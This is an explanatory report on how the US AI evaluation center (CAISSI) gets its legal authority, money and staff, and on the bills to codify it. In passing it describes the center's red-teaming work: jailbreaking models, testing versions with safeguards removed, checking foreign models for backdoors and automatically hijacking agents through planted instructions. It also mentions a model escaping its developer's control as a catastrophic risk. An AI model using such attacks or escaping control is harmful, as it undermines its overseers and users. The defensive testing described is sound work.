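# Legal authority, funding and staffing of the US government's AI evaluation center

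## What the center is and how a US agency gets its powers, money and staff

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the US Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI models, chiefly for capabilities that could threaten national security. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement science and technical standards. As of late November 2026, no statute establishes the center. It receives about $10 million a year and has no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. It cannot compel anyone, and developers and other agencies have no legal duty to heed it, as Transformer's article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) points out.

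### Names since 2023

The center began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). Sources give different founding dates because the institute was announced before it was set up. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, gives 2023, while FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* gives 2024 for both the institute and the consortium of companies and universities that advised it.

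- November 2023: the Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute.
- February 2024: the department names the institute's first leaders and launches the consortium.
- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renames the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- Autumn 2026: CAISI becomes CAISSI.

NIST describes the June 2025 change as a re-establishment, but the center stayed where it was and continued testing models. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, according to Chris MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who works on AI legislation, similarly said in January 2026 that the two versions had "many of the same functions", as quoted by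 MeriTalk.

The center's latest name follows the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the text, which requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their non-statutory documents. The new term covers everything that federal law already defines as AI, so it does not by itself change which systems the center may test. The order also leaves existing statutes unchanged, according to Mondaq's legal summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. Congress had not written the center's name into law, so the name could be changed without Congress, and the new one was in use within two weeks.

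### What the center does

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's official page, lists its functions. Most of the work is testing American models, assessing foreign ones and writing guidance. The list dates back to the department's June 2025 announcement, which SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and technology policy, summarized at the time.

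American developers let the center test their models under voluntary agreements. According to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for an advisory committee, a developer gives the center privileged access to a model before and after release. It also waives its terms of service so that testers may "jailbreak" the model, or try to get around the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. The center then shares its results with the developer in confidence. In May 2026 the center announced renegotiated agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which lets the testers measure capabilities that a model would otherwise refuse to use.

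The center's tests focus on what its page calls "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. For these, the center draws on other agencies through a taskforce it chairs, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). As of March 2026, the taskforce's members included the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. According to its page, the center leads unclassified evaluations, though the agreements of May 2026 also allow testing in classified settings.

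The center has fewer problems getting access to foreign models. It has assessed several Chinese systems, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Both are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, so the center can test them without the developer's consent. It examines their general capabilities and security flaws and checks for hidden "backdoors". It has also built an automated system that searches for ways to hijack AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), typically by planting hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. The system refines its attacks over many rounds and measures how much effort a successful attack takes. NIST told its advisers that the Chinese models were much more vulnerable than the American ones.

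The center's guidance is also voluntary. By March 2026 the center had released draft practices for automated evaluations, a publication on the statistics of test results and another on monitoring models after release. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice dated 24 November, asks for public comment on a further draft. Testers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with a model than without it, for example in planning a biological attack.

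The official list also includes a different kind of task, which is to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The March slides also list the spread and adoption of AI in the US economy first among the center's focus areas. The center therefore both looks for dangers in American models and helps to promote them. These two jobs are compatible as long as buyers prefer tested products, but they conflict when a test turns out badly for an American company.

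Officials do not agree on which task matters most. At the hearing in January 2026, Obernolte called the center's model evaluations essential to giving regulators the tools they need. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, answered that standards were "the focus that they should have". No statute lists the center's duties, so the department can decide which task comes first, and later change that decision, without a vote in Congress.

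### The chain of command

Authority over the center runs down a single line:

President (Donald Trump) → Secretary of Commerce (Howard Lutnick) → Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, who is also the director of NIST (Arvind Raman) → director of the center (Raman, acting)

The president nominates the secretary and the under secretary, and the Senate confirms them. The center's director is appointed within the department and does not need Senate confirmation. Raman has served as director in addition to his own post since July 2026, when the previous director resigned (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). While he holds both posts, he both runs and supervises the center, so the chain of command has one level fewer.

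CAISSI still appears to be part of NIST, although an Associated Press report calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". According to the same report, the head of the center's "parent institute" is also its acting director. The center's page is still on NIST's website, and the notice of 24 November, published two weeks after the report, refers to "NIST CAISSI". The word "independent" is also misleading because Americans generally use "independent agency" for a body outside the cabinet departments, often one whose leaders the president may remove only for stated reasons. The center is inside a cabinet department, and its head has no such protection.

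Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, alongside their formal reporting line. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying the news site The Information, had said in October that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Neither report describes a change in the center's legal position.

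### Authority, money and people

A federal office needs legal authority to act, money that Congress has appropriated, and people it is allowed to hire. It gets each through a separate process and can lose one while keeping the others.

A US agency gets its legal authority from Congress. Congress can create an office by name in a statute and list its duties, and then only another statute can abolish it. More often, Congress gives powers to a department or its head, who then sets up offices to exercise them. Such an office can do whatever those powers cover, such as conducting research, signing agreements and publishing advice. It cannot order a company to hand over a model unless Congress has given the department or its head that power. The department head can also merge, rename or close the office, within any limits Congress has set. A president can use an executive order to direct how existing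 powers are used, but not to create new ones. The next president can withdraw the order, as Trump did with Biden's 2023 order on AI.

An agency needs a separate law for its money, because the Constitution forbids the Treasury to pay out anything without an appropriation. Congress normally provides money in two steps, which different committees handle. An *authorization of appropriations* is a provision in a statute that says how much Congress may appropriate for a purpose, but it provides no money. An *appropriation* is the law that provides the money, normally for one fiscal year, which runs from October to September. Transformer reported in July 2026 that one draft bill would authorize $100 million for the center and another, the AI Security and Innovation Act, $20 million. Passing either bill would not by itself give the center more to spend. The appropriations committees would still have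 to write a larger sum into a later bill, and both chambers would have to pass it.

Congress also often does the reverse, appropriating money for work that has no current authorization of appropriations. It has funded the center for years without passing a bill to establish it. An appropriations act usually gives an agency a lump sum for a broad account. How much reaches a small office inside the agency depends on the instructions Congress attaches and on decisions by the department and the White House budget office.

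To hire someone, an agency needs the legal power to appoint, money for the salary and permission from its superiors to fill the post. For most civilian jobs, it must advertise, rank applicants under government-wide rules and pay on a fixed scale. This process is slow, and the pay for machine learning specialists is far below what AI companies offer. Congress can allow an agency to hire faster or pay more, and the government's personnel office can grant some exceptions. A president can also freeze hiring across the executive branch, and an agency may then be unable to replace staff who leave, even if it has the money.

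Suppose Congress creates an Office of Battery Safety in the Transportation Department, orders it to test batteries for electric aircraft and authorizes $30 million a year. The next appropriations act includes no money for it, so the office exists in law but tests no batteries. A year later Congress appropriates $5 million, but the president has frozen hiring, so the office buys test equipment and has no staff to run it. Meanwhile, the head of another agency has borrowed six engineers and used unspent research money to have them test batteries under the agency's general power to do research. A new agency head could end that work with a memorandum.

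The center is more like the six engineers than the Office of Battery Safety. It has a budget and a staff, and it uses powers that Congress gave to its parent agency.

### Independent judgment

A testing body has independent judgment if it can choose its tests, reach its findings, publish them and have them heard without a superior's interference. It can have some of these freedoms and lack others. For example, its scientists may run every test they think necessary and report the results honestly to a department that keeps them secret. Or they may publish freely, but nobody who decides on a model's release has asked to see the results.

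Superiors legitimately shape much of what a public laboratory does, and the line between direction and interference is not always sharp. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, for instance, recommended that the government evaluate Chinese models for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. This directs what to test and leaves less time for other tests, but it does not dictate the result. An instruction to soften a result, or to withhold it because it embarrasses a company or an official, is more serious because outsiders can then no longer tell what the testers found. Critics interviewed by the Associated Press feared that officials might interfere in this way, altering or muting the center's findings in deference to the technology industry.

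Findings are heard when they reach the people who decide, in time and in the testers' own terms, even if those people don't follow them. A president who reads an assessment and still allows a risky model onto the market has overruled the center without interfering with its judgment.

Independence in this sense is also separate from power over developers. If a developer refuses to hand over a model, the center cannot run its test, even though no superior has intervened. A law requiring developers to cooperate would solve that problem but would not change the secretary's control over what the center may publish.

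## The legal basis the center works on without a statute of its own

The center relies on powers that Congress gave to NIST, NIST's director and the secretary of commerce. Its authority to study AI comes mainly from one section of the NIST Act, the 1901 law that founded NIST's predecessor. Congress added the section through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, almost three years before the Commerce Department announced the institute. The section covers all of NIST's work on AI and names no office to carry it out.

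### What Congress allows NIST to do

The section, 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, gives NIST a few duties and a longer list of permissions. NIST must advance standards, guidelines and "associated methods and techniques" for AI. It must also support work on a framework for managing risk and on standards for trustworthy AI and for detecting bias.

Beyond these duties, NIST's director may support measurement research on almost any aspect of AI, including benchmarks, audits and a system's resistance to attack, and may add any area he considers critical to trustworthy AI. In 2022 Congress also allowed NIST to set up testbeds for studying why AI systems fail, malfunction or succumb to attacks.

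The center's work fits easily within these permissions. Testing what a model can do in a cyberattack is measurement research, and the center's automated search for ways to hijack AI agents is close to what Congress described as a testbed. But Congress permitted this work without requiring it. The department could probably stop testing frontier models and still meet NIST's legal duties, as long as NIST kept working on standards and guidelines.

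A later provision, 42 U.S.C. 18937 (*Artificial intelligence*), does little to change this. Under it, NIST's director "shall continue" to support AI development and carry out the activities of the 2020 act. NIST therefore cannot lawfully stop this work, but it may choose which of its offices does it.

Neither provision gives NIST any power to demand a model, inspect a company or impose a fine. The standards and the risk framework are both voluntary, and Congress barred the framework from requiring the use of any particular technology product.

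Congress authorized appropriations of $64 million for this work in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in fiscal year 2025. These sums covered everything NIST does under the section, and Congress set no figure for later years. But NIST's powers have no end date, so they did not lapse when the funding authorization ended.

The NIST Act also requires NIST's director to keep the House and Senate committees that oversee the agency "fully and currently informed" of all its activities. This general duty covers the center's work, but it does not require NIST to publish anything.

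### How the secretary can organize the department

The secretary's authority to reorganize the department comes largely from *Reorganization Plan No. 5 of 1950*. President Harry Truman submitted the plan under a law that let presidents restructure departments unless Congress objected. The plan transferred to the secretary the functions of nearly every other officer, agency and employee in the department. Section 2, reproduced in Chan Robles' *Department of Commerce*, lets the secretary assign any of these functions to anyone else in the department. The secretary can therefore set up, reshape or close an office without a new law.

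The plan transferred functions that existed in 1950, and Congress gave NIST and its director their AI powers in 2021, so it is unclear from the plan alone whether a secretary could take those powers away from the director. The question has had little practical importance so far, since the director answers to the secretary anyway.

The secretary can distribute only the powers that the department already has, so moving or renaming the center cannot turn it into a regulator. The secretary also cannot cancel a duty that Congress has imposed on NIST. The department's annual appropriations acts have long required it to notify the appropriations committees before it spends money on reorganizing or renaming an office. The committees can object and write restrictions into the next bill, but the notice requirement does not let them veto the change.

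### Why the institute outlived Biden's order

The end of Biden's AI order shows how these powers work together. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived because its legal authority had never come from the order:

1. **October 2023.** Biden told NIST and other agencies how to use powers they already had. Much of NIST's share was writing guidance. A copy of a NIST web page kept by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2025) lists final reports on generative AI, secure software and AI standards, as well as a draft on managing the risk of misuse.
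2. **November 2023.** The Commerce Department announced the institute to help with this work. It could do so because the secretary could organize the department and NIST could already conduct research on AI.
3. **August 2024.** The institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress had given NIST the power to make such agreements, so they did not depend on Biden's order either.
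4. **January 2025.** Trump's revocation canceled Biden's instructions. It did not repeal the statutes, void the agreements or take back NIST's appropriation, and it did not tell the department to close the institute.

The revocation of Biden's order did end a requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety-test results to the Commerce Department. Biden had imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for national defense, and it depended on the president's decision to use the act for this purpose.

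The institute could easily have ended too. Three days after the revocation, Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order and told them to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. Officials could have used that review to close the institute. Lutnick could also have closed it after he took office, or reassigned its staff and left it open in name only. Congress could have barred NIST from spending money on it.

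If any of this had happened, NIST would still have had to work on AI standards and guidelines. It could have given that work to its Information Technology Laboratory, which already helps companies develop voluntary standards. NIST could have dropped the testing of unreleased models more easily because no statute requires it.

### The legal meaning of the two renamings

Lutnick announced the first renaming on 3 June 2025 in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He cited no statute and did not need one, because Congress had never written the old name into law. The department called the change a reform, but the center's powers stayed the same.

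The center's new mission had more effect than its new name. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and he told the center to focus on demonstrable risks. His list of the center's tasks leaves out bias and trustworthiness. Congress gave NIST duties in both areas, but Lutnick could omit them because those duties fall on NIST as a whole rather than on the center. NIST's AI consortium, for example, has a task group on bias and the limitations of generative tools, according to FedScoop.

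NIST needed only an announcement to rename the consortium in 2026. Because it was also changing the group's scope, it asked existing members to sign an amendment to their agreements.

The second renaming followed Trump's "Super Intelligence" order of 29 September 2026, although that order does not tell any office to change its name. It applies to correspondence, websites, reports and "other non-statutory documents", according to the text in Hindustan Times. The center's name had appeared only in documents of this kind. The new name also adds the word "Advancing", which the order did not require. Replacing "AI" with "SI" alone would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation".

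A statute would have only partly protected the center's name. Rep. Lieu's office (2026) has published one of the bills to codify the center, with a section headed "Center for AI Standards and Innovation". If Congress had passed it before September, the center's legal name would have stayed the same, because Trump could not have changed the statute by executive order and he directed agencies to adopt the new term only as far as the law permits. The department could still have argued that its website and letters were non-statutory documents, and used "CAISSI" there.

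An administration could give the center a new public name without changing its legal one, as Trump did with the Defense Department. That department's name is set by statute, but in September 2025 he authorized "Department of War" as a secondary title, and his later orders assign tasks to the "Secretary of War".

Trump acknowledged in his order that the rest requires Congress. He gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence" and any matching amendments to existing laws. In the meantime, the old and new terms are both in use. NIST's 2017 topic page had been retitled *Super intelligence* by 30 September 2026 but still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework". The order does not require agencies to alter historical documents.

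### Why developers can refuse access

Congress has not given NIST or the secretary a general power to demand a model for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (June 2025) found that Congress had enacted no law granting broad authority to regulate the development or use of AI.

In car safety, by contrast, government researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national safety standards, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The center can test an open-weight model that anyone may download, much as a safety agency can buy a car. But it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model, especially an unreleased one with its safeguards removed.

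The Commerce Department has some compulsory powers over AI, but they serve other purposes. In 2026 it used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Transformer. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, but do not require a company to give government testers a copy of it. A secretary might threaten controls to persuade a developer to cooperate, but the center would still have no legal right of access.

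### How the testing agreements work

NIST therefore relies on agreements. Under 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, its director may enter into contracts, cooperative research arrangements, grants and "other transactions", which are flexible agreements exempt from most federal purchasing rules. The director may set whatever terms he considers appropriate, provided the agreement serves NIST's work and the purposes of the 2020 act. A company can therefore agree to share an unreleased model, and NIST can promise confidentiality in return, but NIST cannot use this authority to bind a company that has not signed an agreement.

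The center uses several kinds of agreement. NIST lists a cooperative research and development agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit. Under this kind of agreement, a federal laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities to joint research, but not money. The center also has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during procurement. Procurement could give the government some leverage because it can refuse to buy untested products, but a company that does not want federal customers could ignore that condition.

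The first agreements with developers, in August 2024, were also memoranda of understanding. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their release and to work with it on ways to evaluate and reduce risks.

The developer's consent matters at every stage of a test. The developer decides whether to sign an agreement and provide a model, and after the center reports its findings, whether to fix anything and when to release the model. NIST describes the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements". The center cannot use them to order a fix, and it has no regulatory power to delay a release, even if its findings are alarming.

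Secretary Lutnick could change the center's mission on his own, but he needed the companies' consent to change what they had agreed to. NIST said the agreements renegotiated in May 2026 reflected his directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. NIST also wrote flexibility into the new agreements so that they could keep up with advances in AI.

### The order of 2 June 2026

A month later, Trump added another voluntary arrangement in an executive order that deals mainly with cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to prepare two things.

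The first is a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. The NSA director uses it to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models".

The second is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

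The 30 days are a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. The period ends at the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release. An earlier draft specified 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The order also rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so officials cannot use that section to turn the voluntary framework into an approval system. The clause does not stop Congress from creating such a system or officials from applying informal pressure. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the administration had delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, even though no federal law required the company to obtain a license.

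The order adds little to the center's legal position. It does not name the center, and it requires the three lead agencies only to consult the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST's director. The center was already testing models for cyber capabilities under its own agreements, but no statute reserves that work for it, so Trump could give the NSA a leading role. The agencies could still involve the center. Transformer reported that the center was expected to play a "crucial" part in the administration's work on voluntary model standards.

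### The case for an office without a statute

The same lack of legal protection let the government set up the center quickly. Within ten months of being announced, the institute had agreements with two leading developers. The department could not have begun this work in 2024 if it had waited for Congress to establish the center in law.

The department can also redirect the center quickly as AI changes. Lutnick gave it a new mission without waiting for Congress to amend a list of duties. Around April 2026, he invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it jointly with him, according to a senior Commerce official cited by The Information and relayed by Reuters. That arrangement could help if it brought the center's testers closer to the officials who handle cyber threats. A statute with a fixed reporting line might have delayed or prevented the change.

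But a secretary can use the same freedom to drop a useful line of testing, with no more justification than expanding one would require. A statute can also be flexible. In 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, Congress gave NIST lasting duties on AI and let its director add new areas of research without going back to Congress. Congress could write a similar law for the center, requiring it to exist and to test frontier models but letting its staff choose the tests.

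## What the bills to codify the center would write into law

The center exists only by the department's decision, and codifying it would establish it by statute. Members of Congress have proposed bills to do this since 2024, but none has become law.

- **2024.** Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduce the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), S. 4178. House members propose a comparable center in H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. A nonprofit compares the two bills in the Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024).
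- **February 2026.** Young and Cantwell bring their bill back as S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).
- **April 2026.** Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, offers H.R. 8516, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026).
- **Early June 2026.** Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulate a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).
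- **Mid-June 2026.** Republicans on the House Science Committee publish the text of H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026).

The two 2024 bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The table compares what the four 2026 texts provide for the center.

| | S. 3952 | H.R. 8516 | Great American AI Act draft | H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Location** | In NIST | NIST's director sets it up | In no named agency; the secretary sets it up | In NIST |
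| **Head** | No clause | NIST's director or a designee | Director chosen by the secretary | Director chosen by the secretary through the under secretary |
| **Evaluating AI systems** | Required | Optional | Required | Required |
| **Access to models** | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary for the center, compulsory for licensed auditors | Voluntary |
| **Publishing test results** | Optional, in aggregate | No clause | No clause, except for summaries of outside audits | Optional |
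| **Special hiring** | Extends NIST's authority through 2035 | Extends NIST's authority by two years | Experts without a numerical limit | Up to 15 experts |
| **Authorized sum** | None for the center | $10 million for fiscal 2027 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 |
| **Expiry** | None for the center | Six years after enactment | Three years after enactment | Five years after enactment |
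| **Required audits** | Audits concerning temporary fellows | None of the center | Audits of large developers, twice a year | None of the center |

### Location and leadership

S. 3952 would add a section to the NIST Act, directly after the one on NIST's AI work. NIST's director would have 90 days to establish the center "within the Institute". The bill does not say who appoints the center's director, though a later section mentions the position when it bars the director from spending the Energy Department's money. The Commerce Department would presumably keep filling the post as it does now.

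The 2024 Senate bill, as introduced, would have had the under secretary appoint a director who reported "directly to the Under Secretary" and could hire staff, sign agreements and accept gifts, except from foreign governments. A Senate committee later replaced the whole text, and the 2026 version has no such clause on the director's appointment or reporting line.

Under H.R. 8516, NIST's director would lead the center or name someone else to do it, such as a member of his staff. This would give Raman's current double role a statutory basis. The bill is also the only one of the four texts that could put a Senate-confirmed official in charge by law.

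H.R. 9363 keeps the center in NIST and gives the secretary, acting through the under secretary, three months to appoint a director. The secretary must choose someone with suitable experience, a requirement missing from the other texts, but he also decides whether the appointee meets it. The 16 June text has some drafting errors. It refers to an "Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Innovation", a post that does not exist, and it calls the body the "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in one place and the "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" in another.

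The Obernolte-Trahan draft gives the commerce secretary the most discretion. The secretary would have 60 days to establish the center and another three months to appoint its director. The draft requires the director to work with NIST's laboratories but does not place the center inside NIST, so the secretary could keep it at NIST or move it to another part of the department without asking Congress.

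None of the four texts makes the existing center the new one or transfers its staff and agreements. The department could most simply designate its existing office as the center that the statute requires, but it could also build a new office and let the old one decline.

### What the center would have to do

H.R. 9363 most closely describes the center's current work. It would require the director to set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers, covering classified and unclassified tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The director would have to evaluate "covered frontier systems" from the United States and from foreign adversaries, and could also evaluate any other AI system he considers relevant. He would draft the definition of a covered frontier system, which the under secretary would have to publish within 180 days.

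The bill would require frontier testing, which NIST's existing powers allow but do not require. A commerce secretary who wanted to end the tests would have to ask Congress to change the law or openly neglect a legal duty. The secretary could still limit the tests to a few models, because the bill sets no minimum number and no deadline for a test.

H.R. 8516 would not require the center to test unreleased AI models. The bill lists evaluations of what AI can do first among the activities that the center's work "may include". The director would have to support research on the risks of AI, including "demonstrable safety risks", and assess how AI systems could be used to harm the economy or national security, but could do both without testing any unreleased models. Even the duty to establish the center would apply only if Congress provides money.

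S. 3952 would give the center 17 functions, most of which concern voluntary guidance. The center would assess AI systems using public or volunteered information, catalog existing test methods and help other agencies run their own evaluations. It would also work with the labor secretary on a list of occupations to prioritize for training.

A separate section of S. 3952 covers the more sensitive testing. NIST's under secretary and the energy secretary would jointly run testbeds, using the Energy Department's national laboratories, to look for offensive cyber capabilities and weapons risks. They would also offer developers voluntary tests of *foundation models*, the general-purpose models on which many products are built. The bill does not require either official to give this work to the center. The center could therefore become permanent in law while the national laboratories did much of the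 frontier testing. The testbed program would expire after seven years.

Under the 2024 bill as introduced, the foundation-model tests would have measured bias as well as accuracy, and officials could have produced reports on the results for a general audience. The committee's replacement text, which Cantwell reported to the full Senate in December 2024, omitted both provisions from the testbed section. Trump had not yet returned to office, so his administration's objections to earlier AI policy cannot explain the change.

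Other changes do fit the center's new mission. According to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026), the new version reflects Trump's AI Action Plan and the department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the center. The 2024 bill as introduced would have created an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" and had it write guidelines for "safe" development. The 2026 bill replaces "safe" with "secure" and drops a task on protecting privacy rights.

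The Obernolte-Trahan draft gives the center 27 numbered duties, among them most of those in S. 3952. The duties include evaluating foreign models, studying hardware supply chains and finding ways to use AI against fraud. A list this long offers limited protection, because if the center cannot afford all 27 duties, someone has to decide which to neglect, and that will often be whoever controls its money and staff.

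### Access to models and confidentiality

None of the four texts would let the center require a company to provide a model. H.R. 8516 states that it cannot be read to require a company to share data. H.R. 9363 relies on voluntary agreements and denies the director any "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

To encourage companies to cooperate voluntarily, all three House texts bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information a company shares to regulate that company. H.R. 9363 and the Obernolte-Trahan draft also exempt this information from public-records requests and allow its release only with the company's consent.

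But these clauses could also make it harder to act on what the center learns. If a developer shared safety records that revealed a serious flaw, a regulator could not use those records against the developer and would need to get the evidence another way. It is less clear whether the center's own findings count as information the company provided. If they do, a developer could block publication of an unfavorable result. H.R. 9363 separately lets the director publish evaluations, which suggests that its drafters distinguished the center's findings from company information, but the bill does not define the distinction.

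The Senate bill has a stricter confidentiality clause, under which only the company and the center may see material that the company has marked as confidential. Read literally, this would keep the material from the secretary's staff, the White House and the other agencies in the TRAINS taskforce. It would give the center some privacy from its superiors, perhaps unintentionally, but would make joint testing with intelligence and defense agencies harder. Superiors could still ask for the center's conclusions.

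### What the center could publish

H.R. 9363 has the clearest rule on publishing test results. The director "may" make any evaluation public "as the Director determines appropriate". The director must publish the standards and guidelines that the center helps develop, but only after consulting AI developers.

The bill gives the choice to the director, not the secretary. A director could therefore argue that the 1950 reorganization plan does not let the secretary take over a power that Congress created in 2026. This might help him in a dispute, but it would not protect his job.

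S. 3952 would let NIST's director release aggregated information with identifying details removed. That information could support a report on weaknesses common to many models, but not a public warning about a particular product. H.R. 8516 has no clause on publishing test results.

The Obernolte-Trahan draft would require periodic public summaries of outside audits, but not of the center's own tests. The center's director would decide what to redact to protect trade secrets, national security and public safety. From January 2028, the director would also send Congress and the president an annual report on serious safety incidents, without naming the companies involved.

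### Money, hiring and expiry

The Obernolte-Trahan draft would authorize $300 million over three years, H.R. 9363 $120 million over six, and H.R. 8516 $10 million for one year. The center now gets about $10 million a year, so H.R. 8516 would authorize roughly its current annual budget, H.R. 9363 about twice that, and the draft about ten times that. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

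The draft would also let the center's director charge fees to large AI developers and to the outside auditors the center licenses, up to the cost of the center's work. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account, and the director could spend them "without further appropriation", so the center could still pay for part of its work in a year when the appropriations committees gave it nothing.

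The power to charge fees is the strongest financial protection in any of the four texts, but it would expire with the rest of the section after three years. The director would also have to publish the proposed fees and consider public comments before setting them, which takes time and gives companies a chance to object. A secretary who disliked the center's work could appoint a director who charged very little.

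Both the draft and H.R. 9363 would let the secretary appoint technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. H.R. 9363 would allow 15 such appointments. The draft sets no limit, and it would also remove the cap and the expiry date from NIST's existing hiring authority. S. 3952 would extend that authority through 2035, according to congress.wiki, an unofficial site that summarizes legislation. The 2024 bill as introduced would have extended it for about as long and doubled the number of experts from 15 to 30.

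The secretary would make the appointments under both House texts, whereas the center's director would have made them under the 2024 bill. A secretary may approve the director's choices, but could also leave posts empty or fill them with people he prefers.

All three House texts would expire. After that, the center could stay open under NIST's general powers, but the department would regain the power to abolish it. S. 3952 offers the longest protection because it sets no expiry date for the center. However, it does not authorize a specific sum or settle who runs the center.

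H.R. 9363 authorizes money through fiscal 2032, which ends in September 2032. But if Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the section would expire in December 2031, about three months into that fiscal year.

### How the draft would license outside auditors

The Obernolte-Trahan draft would make the center a regulator for the first time, though mainly of auditors. The center would license "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which would audit the largest AI developers. The audits would cover companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year.

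The process would work as follows:

1. **Rules.** The center's director writes rules on auditors' qualifications, funding and conflicts of interest.
2. **Licensing.** An organization submits its test methods and its plan for making developers correct problems. The director may license it only if he finds that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.
3. **Audit.** Each large developer hires a licensed auditor and gives it the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework and whether that framework is good enough.
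4. **Report.** The auditor reports to the director, who can also ask for its unredacted supporting material. If new information undermines an earlier favorable finding, the auditor has seven days to report it.
5. **Enforcement.** A developer that refuses an audit or misleads the center about one faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. The US attorney general or a participating state attorney general would have to sue to collect it.

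The draft has the auditors look for "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only harm caused in certain ways, such as the model helping to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This is difficult for the auditor to judge, since a model's benefits are often easier to estimate than the chance of a disaster.

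The center's own tests would remain voluntary, but developers would have to give private auditors access, and the center would see what the auditors found. The director could order extra audits, for example after a serious incident or to confirm an earlier result. The center could therefore learn about a closed model even if its developer refused to sign a testing agreement.

Outside auditors would also make it harder for the department to suppress a finding. If an auditor decides that a developer's violation of the audit rules poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have to tell the US attorney general and all participating state attorneys general within seven days, and would not need the secretary's permission. A state could then sue, although the US attorney general could intervene or put the state's case on hold by bringing his own.

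The draft requires conflict-of-interest rules, but developers would still choose which of the center's licensed auditors to hire, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency might attract more clients. The director's power to revoke licenses is meant to counter this, but a director under political pressure could also use it against auditors who were too strict.

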